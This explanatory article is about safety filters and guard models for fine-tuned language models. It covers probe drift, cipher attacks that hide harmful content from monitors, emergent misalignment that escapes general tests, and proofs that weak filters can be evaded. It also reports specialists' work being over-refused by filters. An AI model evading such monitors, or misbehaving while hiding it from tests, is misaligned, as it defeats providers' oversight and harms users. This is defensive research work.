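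A filter's threshold can also stop working while its AUROC stays stable. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount, but that rise can push more requests over a fixed threshold. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests on the base models, and 38–68% on the reasoning models. Thresholds transferred even less well between datasets. The threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19–34% of toxic requests in the independent benchmark.

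In Anthropic's 2026 system, a shifted probe would send the wrong exchanges to the text classifier. It would also distort the final score, because the probe's logit makes up 55% of that score. If fine-tuning lowered every probe logit by 2, the final logit would fall by 1.1, which could lower the estimated probability of harm from 62% to 35%. A provider could send all of a tuned model's traffic to the text classifier until it has rechecked the probe. The classifier normally processes about 5.5% of traffic, so its workload would be about 18 times as large.

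Fortunately, the information a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. When Duan retrained probes on the tuned models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair needs no labelled examples:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the original and tuned models, and record the activations *ψ*(*x*) and *ψ′*(*x*) for each prompt *x*.
2. Fit a map *A* so that *A*(*ψ′*(*x*)) is close to *ψ*(*x*).
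3. Apply the old probe *h* to the mapped activations, so that the score becomes *h*(*A*(*ψ′*(*x*))).

This repaired all 111 of the cases that needed it, though the standard was fairly lenient. A probe passed if it recovered half of its loss or reached an AUROC above 0.70. The probes for harmful requests did much better, returning to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Duan tested only ordinary updates, so it is unclear whether the repair would work on a model that someone had trained to mislead the probe.

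### Training one probe on many tuned models

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (August 2025) tested probes against malicious customers who hide harmful content in training data and requests that look harmless or meaningless. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately on a range of datasets, then trained a single probe on eight of the resulting versions together, four harmless and four malicious. The probe read one middle layer at the last token of the text.

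They then tested the probe on tuned models it had not been trained on and compared it with three monitors that read text: a 2024 Claude model instructed to look for hidden content, the tuned model itself judging its own input, and OpenAI's public moderation tool. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across three harmless and three malicious datasets.

| Monitor | Harmless fine-tunes, unseen | Malicious fine-tunes, unseen |
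|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.6–100% | 96.8–99.5% |
| Separate Claude model | 97.6–99.7% | 80.7–100% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 99.1–99.7% | 88.5–99.7% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 65.9–99.8% | 0–0.2% |

The probe worked on tuned models it hadn't seen in training. The abstract's figure of over 99% accuracy is right on average, but on the three unseen malicious models the probe averaged 98.5%. The Claude model caught everything on two of those, slightly beating the probe, but missed 19% on the third. On one of the malicious models that the probe had seen in training, the Claude model missed more than half. The probe's main advantage is that it never did this badly. Asking the tuned model to judge itself is risky because a malicious customer can train it to judge badly.

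The tests on the malicious models used only harmful requests. A probe that flagged anything in an unusual form would have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show how many harmless but unusual requests this probe would block. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapt to the probe, and every result comes from one base model.

A probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting disguised harm, but adding even one family of disguises to the training data improved it dramatically. This study's probe was also trained on eight tuned versions of the model, whereas Duan's probes were trained only on the original. That may explain why it transferred so well, since training on tuned versions favours features that survive fine-tuning, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. A provider that runs a fine-tuning API already has plenty of tuned models on which to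 train a probe.

### Harm that the filter has no rule against

The moderation tool failed because it could not interpret the text. A provider can reduce such failures by using a more capable classifier, adding a probe, or withholding text that the classifier can't interpret. But a filter can also interpret an answer correctly and still let it through because it wasn't built to detect that kind of harm.

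Emergent misalignment is the clearest example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws and found that it began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in the original study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The implied intent behind the code therefore seems to have mattered, since the flawed code alone did not cause the misbehaviour.

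If the insurer's tuned model began advising customers to withdraw valid claims, a filter for weapons content would give the answer a low score. That score would be correct by the filter's own rules, because the question is innocent and the answer mentions no weapon or dangerous chemical. An exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, would do no better, because bad insurance advice still isn't weapons content. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much either, since it would mostly flag more chemistry.

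Later work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is less uniform. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment is broad but varies between questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had reported that a little extra training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

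Measuring misalignment is part of the difficulty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and that a single rate doesn't show how a model is misbehaving. Its benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, reports refusals, coherence and ability separately, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Weakened refusals are a different failure from emergent misalignment, so a model can pass every refusal test and still give malicious advice.

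*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments with three apparent remedies for misalignment: diluting the harmful training data with other data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and adding instructions during training that account for the bad behaviour. All three hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the training data. A provider that tests a fine-tuned model only with general questions could therefore approve one that still misbehaves on the customer's own subject.

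Activations may eventually help here too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions that four unrelated kinds of harmful training share. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. A provider could in principle measure how far each fine-tuning job moves a model along them. Providers shouldn't rely on this yet, because Rao and colleagues found that internal signs reported in earlier work did not consistently track misbehaviour.

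### What theory says about weaker filters

Even a filter with perfect rules may be limited if it has less computing power than the model it guards. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove two results about filters without access to the model's internals.

For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no input filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. There also exist a model and a measure of harm such that no efficient output filter can tell the model's harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The output result assumes that harm is hard to judge from the text, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. Ball and colleagues accept that an output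 filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

Both proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but can solve only by spending a set amount of time. In the original version, from 1996, the creator multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and sets the puzzle

*S* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

A solver has to square *r* *t* times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The creator knows *p* and *q*, so can compute *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and then *S* = *r*^*e* mod *n*. With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, for example, *e* is 4 and the answer is 2⁴ = 16, without the ten squarings. A model with enough time can solve a puzzle that a filter running for less time can't even distinguish from random data. The proofs also need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

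These assumptions still stand, though recent news has cast some doubt on some of them. A fast way to factor *n* would break both the 1996 puzzle and RSA, a widely used encryption method. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, makes a stronger claim than the article's text, which notes that no AI company has publicly announced breaking RSA.

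Newer puzzles rest on learning with errors, a problem about recovering a secret from noisy equations. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives a faster attack on some structured versions of that problem, but the result is conditional and describes no practical attack. The exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, was refuted in October, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains, but the filter theorems don't assume it. A proof that P = NP would rule out one-way functions, but *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved. If one of the theorems' assumptions did turn out to be false, the proofs would no longer hold, but no actual filter would work better as a result.

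Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability, which goes beyond what their theorems establish for practice. The theorems show that some model defeats every low-compute external filter, so no such filter can be guaranteed to work for every model it might guard. They don't measure how often a real attacker will defeat a particular filter. They also don't cover filters that use the model's internal activations, so the fact that probes need little compute doesn't contradict them.

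An earlier version of the work is more relevant to fine-tuning. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that if the model and a malicious user share a secret, no polynomial-time input filter can work, even one more powerful than the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. The researchers call such cooperation between model and user uncommon, but a malicious fine-tuning customer comes fairly close to it, because the same person trains and prompts the model. That is a good reason to keep auditing fine-tuning jobs before release.

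### What to check for each tuned model

Duan recommends rechecking probes by default whenever fine-tuning changes a model, and the same rule makes sense for the whole filter. A spot check is probably enough after quantisation alone. The procedure below combines the findings above, and its numerical limits are starting points that a provider should adjust.

1. Before fine-tuning, save the original model's activations on a fixed set of unlabelled prompts, along with the filter's scores on a labelled test set.
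2. Run the test set through the tuned model, and add harmful and harmless requests in the customer's own subjects, formats and languages. Score the answers that the tuned model actually writes, since stored answers from the original model won't reveal a change in style.
3. Compare both AUROC and the share of items flagged at the threshold in use. If AUROC has held steady but the flagged shares have moved, recalibrate the threshold on fresh examples.
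4. If the probe's AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more, try the label-free repair and test again. Retrain the probe with labelled examples if it still misses too much, and include the tuned model's activations in the training data for later versions.
5. Read the text classifier's mistakes. A general shift in its scores calls for recalibration, while misses concentrated in one language or format call for new training examples of that kind.
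6. Ask the original and tuned models open-ended questions outside the filter's subject, including some that resemble the customer's training data. Record malicious answers, lost refusals and loss of ability separately.

To be 95% confident that a filter wrongly flags less than 0.1% of a customer's harmless requests, a provider has to test about 3,000 of them and get no false flags. A provider with thousands of tuned models may not be able to test every probe at once. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by their risk of failure, using only information from before the update. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the cases, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the serious failures than simpler methods did.

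Once the model is in service, the flag rate is the easiest sign of drift to monitor. If a filter normally flags 0.05% of a customer's exchanges, the provider should expect about 50 flags in 100,000 exchanges, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 36 or above 64. A count of 90 could mean that the threshold has shifted or that misuse has increased. A count of 20 deserves just as much attention, because a probe that has stopped working produces few flags.

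The provider can also send a small random sample of unflagged exchanges to the text classifier. If the classifier starts flagging exchanges as harmful that the probe scored as safe, the probe needs retesting. A filter also needs retesting when the customer begins serving users in a new language, even if the model's weights haven't changed. None of these signals will reveal emergent misalignment outside the filter's rules, so the provider also has to repeat the open-ended questions and read complaints from the customer's users.

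## Letting customers set the filter's rules

A filter can work as designed and still block the wrong things for a particular customer. A poison-information line, for example, needs answers about lethal doses that a children's homework service doesn't.

Providers can make a filter adjustable by offering a switch or sensitivity level for each category of harm, by letting customers write rules in plain language that a guard model reads each time it runs, or by letting customers retrain the guard model. Switches are simple but can't express exceptions. Written rules can express almost anything, but they take more computing power to apply and the guard model may misapply them. Retraining can produce a fast filter fitted to one set of rules, but the wrong training data can ruin it.

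### Switches and sensitivity levels

The open-source platform that Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe shows how the simplest kind of control works. Its guard model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the platform converts the scores *z* for those two words into a probability:

*p* = e^(*z*_unsafe) / (e^(*z*_safe) + e^(*z*_unsafe)).

The filter flags a text if its score *p* is at least *τ*, a threshold the customer chooses. A text with *p* = 0.6 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7. Customers can set the threshold and the list of active categories separately for each request, so a bank can check for leaked data and a fiction site can switch off the political category while both use the same guard model.

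OpenGuardrails averaged an F1 score of 87.1% on English prompts and 88.5% on English answers. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flags that are right, with recall *R*, the share of violations caught:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Wang and Li tested the filter only on standard benchmarks, so their results don't show whether it stays accurate when a customer changes the settings. For example, switching off one category might weaken detection in the others.

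The large hosting services offer similar controls.

| Service | Adjustable categories | What the levels measure | Loosest standard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, jailbreaks | Probability of harm | Off (the default) |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models | The same, without jailbreaks | Probability and severity | Off (the default) |
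| Microsoft Foundry, classic portal | Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm | Severity | Block high severity only |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Six, including hate, insults, sexual content and violence | The classifier's confidence | None |

Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, which Google's *Safety settings* attributes to "the model's inherent safety". Fine-tuning can weaken that safety, so a customer who tunes a Gemini model has good reason to turn the filters on. An older version of *Safety settings*, written for Google's PaLM models, describes stricter defaults, with all six categories blocking medium-probability and high-probability harm.

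Some of Google's protections are fixed. *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that Gemini's built-in protections always cover. For Google Cloud, *Safety and content filters* lists fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. These descriptions are brief and use different examples, so a customer can't easily tell which protections are fixed.

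A threshold on probability alone can let through content that is unlikely to be harmful but would be serious if it were. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone may get a higher probability score than one about a robot slashing someone, although the slashing is worse. Google Cloud's default method therefore blocks a response if either its probability or its severity reaches the chosen level.

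Microsoft gives customers less freedom. According to its *Configure content filters*, the default blocks content of medium or high severity, and every customer may choose a stricter or looser level, separately for prompts and answers. Only "managed customers" can apply for approval to switch a harm filter off, and the same page says that it is currently impossible to become one, so a new poison-information line could not apply. Yet any customer may switch off the separate jailbreak detector. Unless the detector raises too many false alarms, that is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a crime publisher has an obvious reason to allow violence but much less reason to allow jailbreaks.

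Customers choosing a threshold would benefit from seeing what a filter would flag before it blocks anything. Amazon offers this as an ordinary option, which AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* calls "Detect (no action)". Microsoft requires approval for the equivalent setting on its harm filters, and Google Cloud restricts a setting that returns scores without blocking. Any Google Cloud customer can turn the filters off, but then gets no scores, so the restriction mostly affects customers who want to build their own checks.

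The labels are also easy to confuse. In Amazon's service, a higher filter strength blocks more, as AWS's *API GuardrailContentFilterConfig* explains. On Google and Microsoft, blocking only content rated "high" is the loosest setting short of no filtering. A customer who moves a children's product from Amazon to Microsoft and copies the word "high" would get nearly the opposite of what they intended.

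Even correctly set filters can be imprecise because their categories are broad. Google's "dangerous content" category could cover both a vet's question about sedatives and a poisoner's, so loosening the filter for the vet also loosens it for the poisoner. No current Google or Microsoft category specifically covers medical advice, although the PaLM filters had a medical category.

### Rules in plain language

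A policy-conditioned classifier is a guard model that is given its rules each time it runs. The customer can therefore write "allow doses for veterinary staff, but block advice on sedating a person secretly", and change the wording the next day without retraining the model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, takes a written policy and a text. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, which lets a reviewer see how it interpreted the rule. Mistral AI's Shieldstral, which Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, introduced in July, has 3 billion parameters and skips the reasoning. It takes three inputs: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the text or image to judge. Its output is a single score,

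*s* = e^(*z*_yes) / (e^(*z*_yes) + e^(*z*_no)),

and it flags the content when *s* exceeds 0.5. A customer with ten rules would have to ask ten questions, or combine them into one and lose the ability to see which rule the content broke.

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tied on ordinary safety benchmarks, with an average F1 of 84.9%. Mistral AI also built a test of 52 narrow categories, designed separately from the training categories. Shieldstral scored 91.3% on it and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1%. That gap is probably acceptable for most customers, because Shieldstral is about a seventh of the size and produces one word instead of a page of reasoning.

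Both scores look optimistic compared with results from human-labelled tests. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of four policies: content for children under 13, respect for vegan diets, alignment with a regional culture, and limits on medical advice. Three expert raters scored at least several hundred exchanges for each policy. The table gives F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard, for DynaGuard (a smaller policy-conditioned classifier), and for a small filter that the researchers had trained on these policies in advance.

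| Guard model | Under 13 | Vegan diets | Regional culture | Medical advice | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 69% | 77% | 43% | 77% | 1.17 |
| DynaGuard, 4 billion | 62% | 79% | 32% | 82% | 0.32 |
| PAM filter, 2 billion, trained in advance | 63% | 88% | 54% | 78% | 0.01 |

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 69% would mean that the filter missed 31% of the material unsuitable for young children and that 31% of its flags were wrong. No tutoring company should rely on this filter alone. But part of the problem is that the rule is vague. On the under-13 policy, each rater differed from the average of the other two by about one point on a five-point scale. A customer can make the rule clearer by replacing "age-appropriate" with specific things to allow and block.

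The time a filter spends reasoning varies widely. In *AdaGuard* (2026), Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at the bank Capital One ran gpt-oss-safeguard at three levels of reasoning effort. At the lowest level, it averaged about 8 seconds per item across all their tests and scored 86.7% on custom policies. At the highest, it averaged 63 seconds and scored 77.7%. Mistral AI also ran it at the highest level and got 94.1%, so extra reasoning doesn't always hurt. Mistral AI asked about one category at a time, while Capital One supplied a list of policies, which may have given a long chain of reasoning more chances to go wrong.

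Specialised training also seems to matter less than one might expect. In the Capital One test, Google's Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model with no training as a guard, scored 88.8% on custom policies in about 4 seconds. A provider should compare dedicated guards with an ordinary model before adopting one.

Plain-language rules can fail because the customer wrote them badly. Rules may conflict, leave a term undefined or accidentally permit everything. A guard model that follows instructions well will apply a bad rule as written. Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully tested how their policy-conditioned classifier handles poorly specified or deliberately malformed policies.

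### When the rule changes and the content doesn't

The main reason to use a policy-conditioned classifier is that its decisions should change when the customer changes the rule. The direct test is to keep the same text, swap the rule, and check whether the verdict changes only when it should. A high F1 score doesn't establish this, because a model could score well by recognising generally unpleasant text while ignoring much of the rule's wording.

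Shieldstral's benchmark instead keeps the rule fixed and changes the text. For instance, the model has to judge whether each of two passages describes physical violence, when one describes an assault and the other a kidnapping. This shows that the model can distinguish similar kinds of harm, but not how it responds to an edited rule.

To train its filter, Mistral AI paired the same harmful text with two questions, one about the category it belongs to, where the right answer is yes, and one about a neighbouring category, where the right answer is no. The model has to use the question to get both right. Adding 4.4 million generated examples of this kind raised F1 on a validation set of custom categories from 61.1% to 84.4%. The same language models generated both the validation set and the training examples, so the gain may be smaller on real policies. The added examples also made the model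 flag too much text, with recall rising from 46% to 95% but precision falling from 91% to 76%. Blending the model's weights with those of two other versions brought precision back up to 92% and lowered recall to 86%.

The best evidence on unfamiliar rules comes from NVIDIA's *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), which tested guard models on standard safety categories and on custom policies. Some of these policies contradict the usual categories by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. WildGuard, which has fixed categories and isn't given the policy, scored 83% on the standard tests and 69% on the custom ones. A Llama model trained on the same kind of data, but without reasoning, scored 83% and 85%. Training it to reason before answering raised the custom score to 88%, so most of the improvement over WildGuard on custom policies came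 without reasoning. The custom tests changed the texts along with the rules, so they don't isolate the effect of the rules.

Reasoning raised the time per item by 171%, from a base of only 0.019 seconds on eight processors. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the increase to 35% but lowered the custom score to 85%. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest training one model to answer immediately under familiar rules and to reason first when a customer has changed them.

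A provider can run the missing test itself. It could have people label 200 exchanges from a customer's traffic under both the old rule and the new one, then compare the guard model's verdicts with those labels. The important results are how many of the decisions that should have changed did change, and how many others changed when they shouldn't have.

### Retraining the guard model

A customer whose rules rarely change can build them into the guard model's weights, as in the PAM filter in the table above. Fatehkia and colleagues produced it as follows.

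1. They split a policy into separate rules.
2. Language models wrote user questions that tested each rule, including some that never mentioned its subject directly.
3. Other models wrote answers that followed the rule and answers that broke it.
4. Three language models scored each exchange from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and the average became its label.
5. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a small scoring component for each rule, so that it could check every rule in a single pass.

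The resulting filter ran about 100 times faster than gpt-oss-safeguard and did better on two of the four policies, worse on one and about equally well on the fourth. But every change to the rules requires new data and retraining.

PAM was trained on labelled examples of the task. Less suitable data can do serious damage, as Hossain, Puppala and colleagues reported in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (May 2026). They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that can also weaken refusals in general-purpose models. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none afterwards. All its outputs were then ambiguous, meaning that they neither refused nor gave harmful help.

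They argue that a guard model concentrates its knowledge of harm in a few directions in its activations, which makes it efficient but fragile. To protect that knowledge, they hold those directions in place during fine-tuning.

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the original guard model and find the directions *U* that best separate them in each of several layers.
2. While training on the customer's data, add a penalty for moving along those directions:

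 *L* = *L*_task + *λ* Σ ‖*F* ⊙ *U*(*h* − *h*₀)‖².

Here *L*_task is the error on the customer's data, *h* and *h*₀ are the activations of the tuned and original models on the same safety prompt, and *F* gives more weight to directions in which the activations are large. The sum runs over the chosen layers, and the penalty is averaged over the safety prompts.
3. Every 20 steps, compare the change that would reduce *L*_task with the change that would reduce the penalty. Raise *λ* if they conflict and lower it if they agree.

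With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning.

The evidence for these figures is thin. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so the three rates represent 17, 0 and 15 refusals. Fifteen out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%. The test also identified refusals by keyword search, which suits guard models badly because their job is to label text. A model that correctly answered "unsafe" might well have counted as ambiguous. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored only 5% before fine-tuning and 15% after it.

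Alpaca is also a poor stand-in for specialisation. A hospital adapting a guard model would train it on labelled medical conversations, whereas Alpaca trains a model to answer requests. Granite Guardian may have partly lost its ability to respond with a label. The researchers' internal measurements suggest more serious damage, since the distance between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero. But an exact zero is surprising after such light training, and a numerical fault in that run could also produce it.

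The study also didn't measure how often the repaired models flag harmless text. Its results are still a good reason to test a guard model after any retraining and to keep an unmodified copy running beside it, but the collapse needs to be confirmed on realistic data.

### One model for a clinic and a classroom

Suppose two companies use the same model, one for a medical service for nurses and the other for a tutor for children under 13. Each company writes a short policy, and a policy-conditioned classifier checks the model's answers against it.

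A medical service's filter should allow doses, side effects and frank descriptions of injuries. It should block advice to change a prescription without consulting a clinician, and treatment claims that lack clinical support.

The filter for a children's tutor should allow simple facts about the body and health, and stories with mild peril. It should block medicine doses, advice on taking or stopping medicines, graphic injuries and sexual content.

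The provider adds a fixed minimum that applies to both.

**Fixed minimum.** Block sexual content involving children, help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and help with secretly drugging or poisoning a person.

| The model's answer | Medical service | Children's tutor |
|---|---|---|
| How the heart pumps blood | Allow | Allow |
| The maximum daily dose of a painkiller | Allow | Block |
| A detailed description of an infected wound | Allow | Block |
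| A story in which moonlight cures a dragon's cold | Block, if the classifier reads it as a treatment claim | Allow |
| Advice to stop taking blood-pressure tablets without asking a doctor | Block | Block |
| How to sedate someone without their knowledge | Block (fixed minimum) | Block (fixed minimum) |

The dragon story shows that the tutor's policy isn't just a stricter version of the clinic's. It also exposes a flaw in the clinic's wording, which would block a nurse's harmless request for a bedtime story for a young patient. Adding "presented as fact" after "treatment claims" would fix this.

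The provider should run the fixed minimum as a separate check and combine the results in ordinary code:

block if *s*_fixed ≥ *τ*_fixed or *s*_customer ≥ *τ*_customer.

Customers can edit their own policy and *τ*_customer, but not the fixed check on the left of the "or". If the clinic deleted its whole policy, the fixed check would still stop the answer about sedating someone. Putting both sets of rules in one prompt would take less computation but be much weaker, because a customer could write a rule that contradicts the provider's, and the guard model might apply either one. The separate check adds few false flags for honest customers. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and the customer's check wrongly flags 1%, the two together wrongly flag at most 1.1%.

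The fixed check should be an exchange classifier, so that it can use the question to tell a nurse from a poisoner.

The provider must also make sure each product gets the right policy. Microsoft lets customers name a filter configuration in each request, overriding the one attached to the model. This is convenient for a company with several products, but one wrong name in the tutor's software would give children the clinic's filter. Tying each policy to a separate account or access key would prevent this.

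### Who should decide

The main argument for customer control is that customers know their users better than the provider does. The tutoring company knows how old its users are, and the clinic knows what nurses ask. A provider that sets one rule for both will fail at least one of them. Laws and customs also differ between countries, and the low scores on the regional-culture policy suggest that a provider's general-purpose guard model would enforce local norms badly. Microsoft already holds customers responsible for making their applications comply with its code of conduct, and it would be unfair to give them that responsibility without letting them adjust the filter.

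One argument for letting the provider control the rules is that the customer may be the attacker. A malicious customer would use a policy editor to permit whatever the filter would otherwise block. Honest customers also make mistakes, and a small company may write its policy quickly and never test it. The provider can also see misuse across many accounts, which a single customer cannot.

Much of this disagreement goes away if providers and customers set the rules for different harms. A crime publisher that allows more violence mainly affects readers who chose the book, whereas someone poisoned by a relative with a model's help had no say in the settings. Providers therefore have a strong claim to set the rules on serious harm to third parties, and customers to set them on tone, subject matter and most questions of taste. Children complicate this division because they use an AI tutor without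 choosing its filter, so a provider could reasonably set a second minimum standard for products aimed at them.

A fixed minimum has to be narrow to be fair. If it covered all discussion of poisons, the poison-information line could not operate unless the provider exempted verified users. The minimum also has to be specific enough for customers to know what they can build, and Google's brief examples are not specific enough. Above the minimum, a sensible provider would start customers on moderately strict settings, let them loosen each one deliberately, and record who changed what.

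## Setting the blocking threshold and exempting vetted customers

The right blocking threshold for an output filter depends on how much harm is done by blocking a safe output and by letting a dangerous one through. These harms differ so much between customers that Anthropic and OpenAI now relax part of their filtering for customers they have vetted.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless exchange, and *H* the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful one. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average and allowing costs *pH*, so blocking is the better choice when

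*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Two invented examples show how far the threshold can move. A crime publisher might decide that losing a legitimate scene is three times as bad as printing one that is too graphic. With *B* = 3 and *H* = 1, the filter should block only above 75%. For detailed help with making a nerve agent, *H* might be 30,000 and *B* still 3, which puts the threshold at about 0.01%. At that ratio, stopping one person who would build the weapon justifies turning away up to 10,000 honest chemists.

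Nobody knows the true ratio. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company accepts that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". If one expert's estimate of *H* is ten times another's, their thresholds will differ by nearly as much. *H* should include only the harm the model adds, which is small if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere. A customer may underestimate *H*, because strangers suffer most of the harm, while a provider that fears a scandal may underestimate *B*.

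The rule also needs *p* to be a real probability. A filter is calibrated if about 10% of the exchanges it scores at 10% are harmful. Raw scores often fail this test, partly because developers train filters on far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. If half of the training examples were harmful, and the filter is calibrated for that mixture, the correction is

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *b*),

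where *s* is the raw score and *b* is the harmful share of real traffic. If *b* is 0.1%, a score of 90% means a probability of only about 0.9%. A publisher that applied the 75% threshold to raw scores would lose scenes that had a 0.3% chance of breaking its rules.

Very low thresholds are hard to check, because confirming a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 labelled exchanges, none of them harmful. In practice, the threshold for the most dangerous subjects is therefore largely a matter of judgement.

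### What an average refusal rate hides

A filter can refuse very little traffic overall and still refuse much of one customer's. Anthropic's 2026 filter refuses about 0.05% of production traffic. Suppose a service with that rate handles a million exchanges, 1,000 of them from a toxicology firm, and refuses 500. If 200 of the refused exchanges are the firm's, its refusal rate is 20%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.03%.

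That split is an illustration, but 20% is plausible. In the tests behind its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic trained a filter on variations of newly reported jailbreaks. This cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on GPQA's graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which would have affected mainly biologists.

Exam questions differ from customer traffic, and few measured rates come from working specialists. On rentierdigital.xyz, one developer logged 42 requests to Claude Fable 5, of which 29 went to a different model. The filter was triggered in every session on authentication and in no writing session. A single log is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which reports that many security professionals meet high refusal rates across the leading models.

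In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic tells users to expect frequent interventions in security work. It also advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research and drug development, because the filter catches a large fraction of questions in fields such as virology and toxicology.

These users may not benefit from an improvement in the average. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology interventions by about 85%, with the clearest gains on everyday health and educational questions. Toxicology is still on the list of affected subjects. A provider should therefore calculate refusal rates separately for each customer or profession, and have people read a sample of the refusals wherever the rate is unusually high.

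Wrongful blocks can also reduce safety. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If those users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the provider loses their business and can no longer see their traffic.

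### Responding to a flag

Blocking hurts an honest user more than any other response, so a provider can act on weaker evidence if it responds more mildly. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it offered to pass flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Bricken, Murag and Grace explained in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The threshold rule extends to this case. Let *F* be the cost of giving an honest user the weaker model's answer, and *r* the share of the harm that remains when an attacker gets that answer. Using the weaker model is better than allowing the original answer when

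*p* > *F*/(*F* + (1 − *r*)*H*),

and blocking is better than using the weaker model when

*p* > (*B* − *F*)/(*B* − *F* + *rH*).

With invented values of *B* = 10, *H* = 100, *F* = 2 and *r* = 0.2, the system should allow exchanges below 2.4%, use the weaker model between 2.4% and 29%, and block above 29%. If blocking were the only option, the threshold would be 9%. The weaker model therefore lets the provider act on a larger number of suspicious exchanges while blocking fewer.

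This works only if the harm depends on the model's ability. An older model may be much worse at writing a working cyberattack, but its answers about sedatives would probably still be good enough to help a poisoner, so *r* would be close to 1 and the switch would achieve almost nothing.

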